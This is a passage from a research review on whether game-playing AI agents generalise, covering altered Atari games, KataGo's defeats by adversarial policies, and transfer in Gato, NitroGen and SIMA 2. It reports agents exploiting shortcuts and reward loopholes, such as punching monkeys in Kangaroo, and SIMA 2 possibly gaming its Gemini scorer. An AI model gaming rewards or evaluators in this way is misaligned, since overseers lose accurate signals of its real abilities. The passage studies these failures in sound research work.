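Blüml and colleagues measure these losses after subtracting what an agent that presses keys at random would score, because some changes make points easier or harder to get for everyone:

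performance change = [(altered score − random score in altered game) − (original score − random score in original game)] ÷ |original score − random score in original game|

A random player scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO's lead over random play therefore fell by 85%, from 38.6 points in the original to 5.6 in the altered game. People's lead rose by 55%, from 5.4 points to 8.4.

Some changes didn't lower the agents' scores. When all the bricks in Breakout turned red, PPO scored 413, slightly more than in the original. IMPALA's score in the shooting game StarGunner rose fivefold when the flying enemies stopped moving, and its average across all the altered games stayed above that of expert human players. An agent can evidently depend heavily on one feature of a game and hardly at all on another.

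In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with PPO on 15 games they had rebuilt from scratch. Rebuilding the games let them make changes that HackAtari can't, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. Scores fell under most of the changes, including some that made the game simpler. In several games, the agent failed when only the appearance of the objects changed.

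### The shortcut in Pong, step by step

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, worked out what had gone wrong in Pong. Each player moves a paddle up and down. The agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own, so it has to move its paddle to where the ball will arrive.

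The game's program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore meet the ball nearly every time by using the height of the opponent's paddle to position its own. The reward depends only on whether the agent's paddle meets the ball, so training reinforces this shortcut just as it would reinforce watching the ball. The opponent's paddle is even the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the Atari screen.

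Delfosse and colleagues noticed the shortcut in a SCoBot, an agent they designed to work from a list of objects and the distances between them instead of pixels. Its policy is a decision tree that a person can read. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

To find out whether ordinary agents did the same, they made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agents could still see the ball and their own paddle, which was all they needed to return a shot, but those that had learned from pixels fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had not revealed this weakness in an earlier check. The maps had marked the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that understood the game.

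The frozen opponent in the table exposes the same shortcut. The opponent's paddle stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent, so the cue is wrong just when the agent needs it. Delfosse and colleagues also removed the opponent from the list of objects a SCoBot could use. The resulting agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible, which confirmed that it didn't need the opponent's position.

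Giving an agent a list of objects does not by itself prevent shortcuts, since the first SCoBot had such a list and still used one. In the HackAtari tests, agents given object lists coped with colour changes, but most gameplay changes still caused large losses. SCoBots did best, with losses under 30% in nine of the 15 games.

### Whether the tests are fair

A superhuman score at Pong does not show that an agent can follow a ball, because in training an agent that watched the opponent's paddle got as many points as one that watched the ball. The experiments tested whether a score is evidence of the skill a person would need to get it. It is still reasonable to defend the agents, since they were trained only to score points in one fixed game. A developer who wants an agent to cope with red boxers can train it with boxers of many colours.

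In some games, the reward conflicted with the apparent goal, and the agent learned to pursue the reward. The kangaroo in Kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents stay there and punch. HackAtari's version without monkeys removes their main source of points. If an agent then scores zero, we can conclude that it never learned to rescue the joey, but not that it misread the screen. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their agent completed the level.

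People also do worse after some changes. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, they lost 37% of their performance by the formula above, while PPO lost 98%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned a safe route through the old maze that didn't work in the new one. Learning such a route would be a human case of overfitting. The change to Bank Heist adds police cars that constantly chase the player but also raises the reward for a robbery, so whether it makes the game easier depends on how well the player can escape. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues warn that changes that may alter the difficulty or the best strategy make comparisons ambiguous.

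The human comparison also has weaknesses. The participants were beginners with plenty of room to improve, whereas PPO was already within a point of the maximum in Boxing. People always played the altered version last, so part of their gain may have come from practice. The study's example instruction page included a hint the agents did not get, that all the cars have stopped. In altered Pong, people averaged −12, barely better than PPO's −15, and both lost heavily. The data therefore show that people kept or improved their modest skill, but not that they played the altered games well. The agents' collapse after a change of colour is strong evidence even without the human data, because a red boxer is no harder to control than a white one.

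### KataGo's defeats and its defences

All these agents lost when the game changed, but KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, lost under the normal rules to an unusual opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general.

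The adversary's main method was the cyclic attack. KataGo builds a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones but overestimates how safe the ring is and doesn't defend it, so the adversary captures the whole ring. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

KataGo is still superhuman on average, and an opponent trained specifically to beat it is arguably a very severe test. But KataGo can fail to recognise the danger to a ring of stones, which amateurs easily learn to see.

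KataGo's developer responded from December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The retrained KataGo defended well against the original adversary. But a newly trained adversary, also using a cyclic attack, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move (about 64 are enough for superhuman play). Another adversary used a different attack, inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version at 512 steps per move.

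For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program, won 81% of games against it at 512 steps. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, and cyclic attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither side would choose.

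Hardening made attacks harder to find and less reliable, especially when KataGo searched deeply, but as of May 2024 it had not removed the weakness. KataGo learned to handle the examples it trained on without learning in general that a ring of stones can be captured.

### Agents built on foundation models

A foundation model might avoid the Pong shortcut because it has learned from text that the aim is to hit the ball. *JAXtari* leaves that test to future work. On Atari, the result would be hard to interpret for now, because a poor score on an altered game tells us little unless the model plays the original well. In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had models that process both images and text, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, play 20 unaltered Atari games, which paused while the models chose their moves. Agents trained on a single game came first in 14 of the 16 games where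 a comparison was possible. The models often misjudged which way an object was moving.

Language models have coped well with some changes to simple board games. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), they played disguised versions of tic-tac-toe. One version left out the game's name and replaced X and O with B and W, and others described the positions and moves in different words. The models played about as well as before, so they were not just reacting to the familiar symbols. But they often recognized the game from its rules, so they could have used strategies they remembered.

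*Game Arena* (2026) had language models play chess from 20 common openings instead of the usual starting position, and their ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the leading models did not rank highly just because they played a few openings well. But the ranking could stay the same even if every model played worse, and common openings are well documented, so the models may already have known them. On SpireBench, the card game with renamed terms, models did rely partly on prior knowledge.

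A stricter test would change the game so that a remembered strategy becomes wrong. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) does this by asking models to judge the same board under the usual rule and under its inverse. Robot policies built on foundation models have also been tested with altered scenes and instructions. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that rewording instructions lowered performance by anywhere from 10 to more than 56 percentage points.

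### What the failures of specialists leave open

An agent trained on many games might have fewer shortcuts. Breakout has no opponent, so an agent that plays it has to learn to follow the ball, and it could use that skill in Pong. But a single network can recognise which game is on the screen and keep a separate shortcut for each one. The CoinRun results are compatible with both possibilities, since training on 100,000 levels left the shortcut in place, while slightly varying the coin's position removed it. The benefit of more games depends on whether they break the particular link the agent relies on, and tests on specialists can't settle that for a generalist.

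Researchers could run the same tests on a generalist agent by altering one of the games it trained on. If its score stayed about the same, that would be good evidence that it had learned how the game works and not just its surface details. But it would be weak evidence of how well the agent would do in a game it had never played.

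## Whether training on more games helps with a new one

Researchers train an agent on a wide range of games, then compare it, in a game it has not played, with an agent that has had narrower training or none. Most of the studies below compare it only with an agent that starts from scratch, which shows whether the earlier training helped. To find out whether the variety of that training mattered, and not just the amount, researchers have to vary the number of games while keeping the total amount of play the same.

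### More levels and more tasks

The simplest way to add variety is to add levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple games, including CoinRun, with levels generated by a program. For each game, the researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on levels they had not seen. With small training sets, agents scored much lower on the new levels than on the training levels in almost every game, and some needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close this generalisation gap. In many games, a larger training set even raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues think that a wide mix of levels works as a curriculum, because what an agent learns on one level helps it with another.

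In another experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels, which is roughly how an Atari game works. They learned to pass the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. But testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Variety therefore prevents agents from memorising levels. But Cobbe and colleagues never tested an agent on a different Procgen game from the one it was trained on, so every test level had the same rules, controls and goal as the training levels.

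In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind trained agents in XLand, a 3D simulator that generates both the terrain and the rules of the games played on it. The training process chose new tasks based on the agent's performance, and each generation of agents learned partly from the best agent of the previous one. The final agents had at least some success on all held-out tasks except a small percentage that were also impossible for people. With a little fine-tuning, they also learned more complex tasks outside the training range.

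A later agent, AdA, adapts to a new task without any change to its weights, by remembering what it tried in earlier attempts and what happened. According to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a wider pool of training tasks helped AdA adapt within a few attempts. The full pool held 25 billion tasks, but the teacher agent that AdA learned from trained for only 25 billion steps, so it can have seen only a small part of the pool. Training took about five weeks, and AdA was still improving when it ended.

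An agent that faces new rules in almost every task gains little from remembering old solutions, so this kind of training rewards learning how to explore. However, all 25 billion tasks use the same simulator, body, controls and physics, and a commercial game may differ in all of these.

### One network for hundreds of tasks

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, studied tasks with much less in common. They trained Gato, a network with about 1.2 billion parameters, on text, captioned images and recordings from 604 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and a real robot arm. Gato converts all of this into one kind of sequence and learns to predict the next word or action. In more than 450 of the 604 tasks, it scored at least half as well as the specialist agents it was trained to imitate.

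Gato had trained on those tasks. To measure transfer, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the data and trained smaller versions of Gato on different subsets of the remaining data. They then fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations of a removed task and compared it with a network that had no pretraining.

| Removed task | Pretraining on all remaining data | Pretraining on the same family of tasks | Pretraining on text and images only |
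|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | Best result | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a smaller margin | Second best | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than the same family | Close to the maximum score | Some benefit |
| Boxing, an Atari game | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

In Boxing, the network without pretraining seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suggest that the game looks too different from the rest of the data. But pretraining on other Atari games didn't help either, so differences between Atari games are also part of the problem. Reed and colleagues cite earlier research that found transfer between these games difficult because they differ in appearance, controls and strategy.

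Pretraining helped a lot when the new task was close to an old one. In Gato's training data, the robot arm always stacked a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues then fine-tuned Gato on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, and it succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch succeeded in 0.5%. The comparison may be slightly uneven, because they also added simulated demonstrations of the new task to Gato's fine-tuning.

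At about the same time, *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) reported a more encouraging result on Atari. Its network learned from recordings of another agent at every stage of training, from beginner to expert. It learned to predict the next action and how many more points the player would score. During play, it picks a future score that is high but plausible, then takes an action that fits it. With one set of weights, it scored 126% of the human level across its 41 training games.

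The five held-out games were two maze games, two shooters and Pong. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the network on each game, using 1% of the available recordings, and did the same with several other pretrained agents. All the pretrained agents beat an agent that learned from the same 1% with no pretraining.

That agent used CQL, a different algorithm from the Decision Transformer, so the Decision Transformer's lead over it reflects both pretraining and a better method. Comparing CQL with and without pretraining is fairer, and the pretrained version did better there too. Pretraining on other Atari games can evidently help with a new one, even though it didn't help Gato in Boxing.

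More recent results are also uneven. The agent in *MHWA* (2026) was competitive with earlier agents on held-out Pong and Yars' Revenge after brief fine-tuning, but weaker on Robotank.

### Leaving one game out of SIMA's training

Google DeepMind's first SIMA study used modern 3D games, which have more in common than Atari games do. In most of them, a character walks around a landscape, picks things up and opens menus. The researchers trained a separate agent on each environment and counted its score there as 100%. They report that an agent trained on all the environments averaged about 165%, while agents scored about 90% in an environment withheld from their training.

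The 165% result shows that recordings of other games improved play in a game the agent also trained on. But the generalist had more recordings than any specialist, so the advantage could come from the amount of data as well as its variety. The 90% result is better evidence of transfer, since the agent had no practice in the withheld game while the specialist had trained on nothing else. But it is relative to the specialist's score, so the agent could reach 90% and still play badly if the specialist also played badly. The tasks were also short, at about ten seconds each. An agent that received no instructions still scored just above 30%, because wandering and gathering resources sometimes completes a task by accident.

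Despite their similar averages, the agents had different strengths. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), the technical report on SIMA, explains that the specialists were good at interactions peculiar to their game, while the agents that had never played it were better at skills common to many games, such as navigation. SIMA 2 did better than the first SIMA in held-out environments, but it also has a Gemini model at its core, so its improvement can't be credited to a wider range of games.

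### NitroGen's 40,000 hours of video

To train SIMA, Google DeepMind recorded people playing games, and the cost of such recordings limits how many games an agent can learn from. NitroGen, which researchers at NVIDIA and several universities presented in January 2026, learns from videos that players had already put online. Ordinary gameplay videos don't show which buttons the player pressed, but some players add a small picture of a gamepad to a corner of the screen, with buttons that light up when pressed. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of these videos and built software to read the button presses from the picture.

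The software first finds the gamepad by comparing 25 frames of each video with about 300 known gamepad designs. A network then estimates the joystick positions and which buttons are down from pairs of consecutive frames. To train this network, the researchers pasted gamepads with random button presses onto game images, which gave them 8 million frames with known answers. On new recordings of six games, the network identified the buttons correctly in 96% of frames. Its estimates of joystick position had an R² of 0.84, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

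Players spend much of their time pressing nothing, so an agent trained on all the footage did nothing too often. The researchers kept only the stretches in which the player was active at least half the time, which left about 40,000 hours. They also covered up the gamepad shown in the corner of every video, because the agent could otherwise have learned to read the right action from it, a shortcut much like the one that agents found in Pong.

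The collection covers more than 1,000 games, but very unequally. *NitroGen* reports that 15 games have over 1,000 hours each, so together they account for more than a third of the total, while 233 games have less than an hour each. Action role-playing games, in which the player fights in real time and develops a character, make up 35% of the hours, and platform games make up 18%. Games played with a keyboard are rare.

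NitroGen has 500 million parameters and takes in one frame at a time. A vision network called SigLIP 2 turns the frame into 256 tokens, lists of numbers that each summarise part of the picture. A second network starts with random noise and refines it in 16 rounds into the next 16 controller inputs. Producing several inputs at once makes the movements more consistent. Adding past frames didn't help. Because it works from a single frame, NitroGen has no memory of what happened earlier in a game, and it can't follow instructions or plan far ahead.

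The researchers tested NitroGen on 30 tasks in ten commercial games: 11 fights, 10 navigation tasks and 9 tasks each built around something unique to its game. People judged whether the agent had succeeded. The test software froze the game while the agent computed its next inputs, so responding slowly did not put it at a disadvantage. Without fine-tuning, NitroGen completed between 38% and 62% of tasks, depending on the type of game and task.

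Some of those games may have been in the training videos. NitroGen did about as well in games that generate new levels for each attempt as in games with fixed levels, so it wasn't only replaying remembered routes. But, as with Procgen, results on new levels don't show how the agent would do in a game it had never encountered.

### What "up to 52%" means

The evidence on unseen games comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers left one game out of the pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the resulting agent on a limited number of hours of that game and trained a second agent from scratch on the same hours, with the same architecture and computing budget. They did this for two games, a 3D action-RPG and a roguelike with randomly generated levels and an angled overhead view.

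*NitroGen* reports that pretraining gave "up to 52% relative improvement in task success rates". The May 2026 version of the paper includes the absolute rates behind that figure.

| New game and tasks | Hours of the new game | From scratch | After pretraining | Difference in points | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-RPG, combat | 30 | 48.3% | 73.3% | 25.0 | 52% |
| Action-RPG, navigation | 30 | 48.0% | 60.0% | 12.0 | 25% |
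| Action-RPG, game-specific | 30 | 63.3% | 66.6% | 3.3 | 5% |
| Roguelike, average | 60 | 48.1% | 53.0% | 4.9 | 10% |
| Roguelike, average | 120 | 57.8% | 65.6% | 7.8 | 13% |
| Roguelike, average | 240 | 76.0% | 81.0% | 5.0 | 7% |

The headline figure of 52% is a relative improvement, which is the difference between the two success rates divided by the rate from scratch. In combat, the best of the six comparisons, the success rate rose by 25 points, from 48.3% to 73.3%, and 25 ÷ 48.3 is about 0.52. The figure does not mean that the agent succeeded in 52% of tasks in an unseen game. Failures in combat fell by almost half, which is a large benefit. The other gains ranged from 3 to 12 points.

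The researchers attribute the difference between the two games to the training data, which contained far more action-RPGs than roguelikes. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the agents also had different amounts of data from the new game. The action-RPG agents had 30 hours and the roguelike agents had 60 or more, and pretraining often matters most when there is little other data to learn from. Within the roguelike, the benefit showed no steady trend as the data doubled and doubled again, rising from 4.9 points to 7.8 and then falling to 5.0.

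In the roguelike, collecting more recordings of the game helped more than pretraining on other games. With 60 hours of recordings, pretraining on about 1,000 other games added 4.9 points. Doubling the recordings to 120 hours, without pretraining, added 9.7. A developer interested in only one game would therefore have gained more from another 60 hours of recordings. However, pretraining only has to be done once and can be reused for every later game.

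Two games are a small sample, and the smallest differences may be due to chance. In the tests without fine-tuning, each task had five attempts, so one extra success would raise a task's success rate by 20 percentage points. If the fine-tuning tests were of similar size, a gap of 3.3 points means little.

### Three explanations of transfer

An agent that has played many fantasy games might learn a new one unusually fast for any of three reasons. It may already be able to pick out characters, health bars and ledges on a screen. It may know the genre's conventions, such as which stick moves the character. Or it may have become better at learning, so that it learns more from each hour of play even when the rules are unlike any it has met. Visual skill helps little in a game that looks unlike the others, and conventions can mislead an agent when the rules are unusual. An agent that has become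 better at learning should have an advantage in both cases.

Visual skill accounts for some of the transfer, but not all of it. Pretraining on text and captioned images helped Gato collect apples in a 3D world, though nothing in that data taught it which actions to take. But pretraining on all of Gato's other data also improved its performance on pole and assembly tasks, which involve no images. In Goat Simulator 3, the SIMA agent that had never played the game did about as well as the specialist, even though the researchers had not adapted its vision networks to that game. Lee and colleagues also found that networks pretrained only to represent what was on the screen transferred less well than the Decision Transformer, which had learned to act.

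NitroGen's results fit the second explanation best. Pretraining helped most with combat and navigation, which work similarly in many games, and hardly at all with tasks specific to the new game. SIMA's agents showed the same pattern. If pretraining had made NitroGen a better learner in general, NitroGen should have learned the game-specific tasks faster too. The agent trained from scratch succeeded in only 63% of those tasks, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

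The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from conventions or vision, because fights also look alike in many games. One test would be to give the agent trained from scratch NitroGen's finished vision network but an untrained action network. If it then matched the pretrained agent, the benefit would be mostly visual. Another test would be to reassign the buttons in the new game. The screen would look the same, but habits about which button does what would be wrong, so any remaining advantage would have to come from something else.

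Other studies provide evidence for the third explanation. *Kinetix* (2024) trained an agent on randomly generated physics puzzles, then tested it on held-out tasks, two of which required it to make a simulated body hop or walk. The agent couldn't do either without further training. After fine-tuning, it did both competently, while agents trained from scratch with the same practice could not do so reliably. An agent that fails at first but then learns faster has gained something that a zero-shot test can't detect. However, on one of the four tasks that *Kinetix* examines individually, the pretrained agent learned more slowly than the one trained from scratch.

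*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) more directly separates existing knowledge from faster learning. Onoda and colleagues built a world model, which predicts the next screen but doesn't choose actions, and pretrained it on recordings of 16 or 17 of the abstract games in ARC-AGI-3. Then they ran it on a recording of a game left out of pretraining, updating its weights after every step. For each of 69 "mechanics", rules such as "this tile rotates whatever lands on it", they measured the share of changed cells the model predicted correctly.

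| World model | Before seeing the mechanic | After one to four occurrences | Over the whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then no further learning | 1.8% | not given | 18.4% |
| No pretraining, learns during the game | 3.9% | 13.7% | 35.0% |
| Pretrained, learns during the game | 3.7% | 41.9% | 69.1% |

Pretraining on earlier games mostly helped the model learn faster. The two models that learned during the game were equally bad at predicting a mechanic before it had occurred, so pretraining had not taught the new rules in advance. After a few occurrences, the pretrained model was three times as accurate as the other.

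Even here, though, part of the speed comes from having already learned what games are like. The model without pretraining wrongly changed about ten times as many cells that should have stayed the same, so it was still learning that most of the screen doesn't move. A model that has already learned this can use its training on the new game to learn what does change. Better prediction also improved play only modestly. When Onoda and colleagues used the pretrained model to guide a simple exploring program, the program's efficiency score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 100.

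### How far breadth can take an agent

Researchers who favour breadth point out that language and vision models improved as developers trained larger networks on wider data. Reed and colleagues add that general methods have tended to overtake specialised ones because they make better use of growing computing power. They propose to keep widening the training data towards covering any task, behaviour and body of interest, so that a new task would need only a little extra data. Google DeepMind likewise expects SIMA to become more versatile as it trains on more worlds. Pretraining on games also raised success on simulated robot tasks from 85.90% to 90.55% in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (2026).

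Training on more games could help with a new one in two ways. With enough training games, any new game might resemble one the agent has trained on, which is coverage. Variety might also make the agent better at handling games that resemble none of them. Either would produce a useful agent, but by Chollet's definition, coverage adds little to intelligence because it leaves the agent less to work out in each new game. NitroGen's advantage in combat looks like coverage, while the faster learning that Onoda and colleagues measured is closer to the benefit of variety.

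Using a variant of their model, Onoda and colleagues also compared adding more games with adding more recordings of each game, which most studies don't do. The model's errors on five held-out games fell steadily as the number of pretraining games rose to 20, while using more than two recordings of each game helped little. For the same total amount of data, more games worked better than more recordings per game, except when that total was smallest. This is good evidence that variety itself helps, though the games all share one simple visual format and the model only had to predict them. NitroGen's experiment compares pretraining on about 1,000 games with no pretraining, so it doesn't show whether 100 games would have worked as well.

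Broader training can also leave an agent worse at the games it already plays. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44. This may be because Atari made up less than a fifth of Gato's training data, not because the other tasks interfered. Reed and colleagues expect a larger network to narrow the gap. In Lee and colleagues' study, too, agents trained on a single Atari game were still the best at that game.

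Lee and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond Atari, where every game has the same screen format and set of actions. They also warn that Atari recordings may be too few and too similar to produce the steady improvement seen in language models. NitroGen's recordings are much more varied, but they concentrate on action games, and its developers expect this to limit transfer to strategy and simulation games, which depend more on planning.

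## Tests in commercial 3D games the agent was not trained on

*NitroGen* reports gains in unseen games after the agent had trained on at least 30 hours of each. A zero-shot test allows no training on the game being tested. Since 2025, several groups have run zero-shot tests in commercial 3D games, which are long, varied and not designed to test AI. Because game designers borrow from one another, a game missing from an agent's training can still contain many things the agent has practised. The value of a good result therefore depends on how much of the game was new to the agent.

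### How SIMA 2 works

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast Gemini model, that Google DeepMind trained further to play games. Suppose a user types "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato". The model receives the current screen image along with recent images, earlier instructions and its own past remarks. It then produces text in a fixed format, which can include private reasoning (a ripe tomato is red, and there is a red house down the street), a reply to the user and a short series of actions. A simple program translates the actions into key presses, clicks and mouse movements, and the process repeats with the next image. The agent gets no coordinates or other data from inside the game.

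Gemini performs very poorly in 3D environments without extra training. *SIMA 2* reports that in the agent's ten training environments, the unmodified Flash-Lite model succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even though the researchers had put considerable effort into the prompts. A model that can identify a campfire may still be unable to move the mouse the right distance to face it.

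Most of the extra training data came from recordings of people playing. In some sessions, one person played freely and described the actions afterwards. In others, one person gave live instructions and another carried them out. The recordings contained no reasoning, so the researchers had Gemini Pro write thoughts and remarks to fit a small number of good ones. They mixed the gameplay with ordinary Gemini pretraining data to preserve the model's other abilities. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on tasks that each had a saved position, an instruction and a way of checking the result.

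The mixing preserved most of those abilities. After both stages of training, the model scored 8.4% lower than the original on a coding test, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science. *SIMA 2* calls this a minor regression, but a drop of almost a fifth in science matters if the aim is an agent that is general in every respect.

SIMA 2 was trained in three research simulators and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Satisfactory and Valheim. In these environments, it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players under the same time limits. It was weaker at combat and gathering resources. Every test began from a saved position that was not in the training data, but the menus, maps and items were familiar.

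### Results in ASKA and Minecraft

The researchers measured performance in two held-out games, ASKA and Minecraft. In ASKA, the player builds a Viking village and gives its inhabitants jobs. The game has been available only since June 2024, in early access, so Gemini probably learned much less about it from the web than about older games. Gemini had probably learned much more about Minecraft, and the researchers used that game to see how far SIMA 2 could rely on this knowledge. They took 50 combat, gathering and crafting tasks from MineDojo, a collection of Minecraft tests. Each task had 15 random starting configurations, for a total of 750.

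| Player | ASKA | Minecraft (MineDojo) |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 1 | Only the most basic tasks | Succeeded at 2 of the 50 tasks, so at most 4% overall |
| SIMA 2 | More than 10 points above SIMA 1 | Succeeded at 26 of the 50 tasks, more than 10 points above SIMA 1 overall |
| People playing for the first time | About 32%, on 25 tasks | About 19%, on 16 tasks |

SIMA 1's two successes in Minecraft were harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. In ASKA it could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it. *SIMA 2* gives the new agent's lead as "over 10%", which must mean percentage points, because a 10% relative gain on SIMA 1's near-zero success rate would be negligible. The 26 tasks do not amount to a success rate of 52%, since the agent could have succeeded at a task from only one of its 15 starting configurations. *SIMA 2* describes the agent as approaching the level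 of first-time players, so its success rates were presumably between 10% and the human figures. If so, it failed at most of what it tried in both games.

In the first SIMA study, the agent achieved about 90% of a specialist's score in an environment withheld from its training. Google DeepMind has since made the tests stricter. For many tasks, the message that signals success must now stay on the screen for several seconds, and in some the agent must stop acting once it has finished. These changes make an agent less likely to get credit for completing a task by accident.

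Some of SIMA 2's improvement came from recognising familiar objects drawn in an unfamiliar style. SIMA 1 had learned about campfires in other games but struggled to apply this in ASKA, where campfires look different. SIMA 2 looked around, noticed a possible campfire in the distance, walked to it and reported that it had found one. It also read the text in new menus to choose the right buttons.

In Minecraft, SIMA 2 combined Gemini's knowledge with control skills learned in other games, such as facing a block and holding down the mouse button. Gemini could have learned from text that coal comes from a particular kind of block, but no recording had shown the agent how to mine it in Minecraft. Combining the knowledge with the skills is a useful kind of transfer, even though the knowledge was not new. According to Playground.ru's *Команда из четырех ИИ-агентов Gemini 4 Argon полностью прошла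 Minecraft*, the four Gemini 4 agents that finished Minecraft in 2026 did not face the same control problem because they received the game state as text and acted by writing code.

We can't tell from comparing SIMA 1 and SIMA 2 how much each source contributed, because the underlying model, the training data and the training method all changed. Scores for the unmodified Gemini in ASKA and Minecraft would help, but *SIMA 2* reports its scores only for the training environments. If Gemini also scored about 5% in the held-out games, most of SIMA 2's success there would depend on gameplay training. A much higher Gemini score in Minecraft than in ASKA would suggest prior knowledge of Minecraft.

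### What the human scores measure

First-time players seem the natural comparison for an agent new to a game. Google DeepMind recruited participants who had played video games but not these two, and gave them written instructions on the controls and main rules. It counted only their first attempts, because a person could learn how the game worked and where things were within two or three tasks.

Scores of 32% and 19% are surprisingly low for tasks such as gathering wood, largely because of the time limits. People more often failed because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they explored badly. In the training environments, where some limits were as short as three seconds, even experienced players often ran out of time because they started slowly, had trouble with the controls or had connection delays. A person who knows what to do but runs out of time after pressing the wrong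 key gets the same zero as an agent that goes the wrong way. *SIMA 2* warns against reading too much into the comparison.

The samples are also small. If each task had a single attempt, the human scores correspond to 8 successes out of 25 in ASKA and 3 out of 16 in Minecraft. One more success in Minecraft would have raised the human score from 19% to 25%.

Counting only first attempts also leaves out the period when people improve fastest. This is fair if the aim is to compare how well people and agents can play a new game when they start. But by Chollet's definition of intelligence, the second and third attempts matter more than the first. SIMA 2 has a short memory, because a longer one would slow its reactions, and its weights do not change during play. It therefore can't carry much from one task to the next unless its developers train it again.

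### Worlds generated by Genie 3

ASKA and Minecraft are open worlds in which the player gathers, builds and fights, as in most of the training games. The researchers therefore tried SIMA 2 in two settings less like the training games, but they did not measure a success rate in either.

One of these games was The Gunk, a story-driven platform game in which the player cleans up a planet with a handheld suction tool. No training game contained this tool, but SIMA 2 worked out from the words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" on the screen that it had to hold down the mouse button to use it. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of the game, and the researchers stopped there. The trial shows that SIMA 2 could carry out unfamiliar steps, but a person gave it instructions throughout, so it doesn't show whether SIMA 2 could decide which step came next.

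The other setting was worlds generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces an interactive scene from a text description or a starting image. Genie 3 predicts what the screen should show after each key press instead of using a conventional game engine. SIMA 2 had trained only in games and research simulators, but it could find its way to named objects in photorealistic streets and landscapes.

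Generated worlds are attractive as tests because nobody can have written a walkthrough for them beforehand, and researchers can produce as many as they like. But they are new mainly in appearance and layout. Gemini was trained on many pictures of streets, shops and mushrooms, and walking towards one takes the same keys as in a game. These trials therefore test recognition and navigation more than the ability to learn new rules. They are also harder to score, because no game program records what the player has achieved.

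### Learning a new game without human examples

*SIMA 2* acknowledges that it may be unreasonable to expect an agent to handle new objects and rules without practice. In a further experiment, the researchers let SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposed a task that seemed achievable in the current situation, and SIMA 2 attempted it. Another Gemini model scored a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The researchers then trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeated the process.

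They first tried this on a fixed set of tasks in ASKA, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

The same kind of model supplied both the training signal and the final score, so part of the improvement could come from the agent learning to do what that model scores highly, rather than getting better at the tasks. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A second trial is more convincing because it measured progress by the game's own milestones. After practising tasks that Gemini proposed, the agent got much further through ASKA's sequence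 of tools and buildings and built a shelter within an hour, although a person still told it what to do next.

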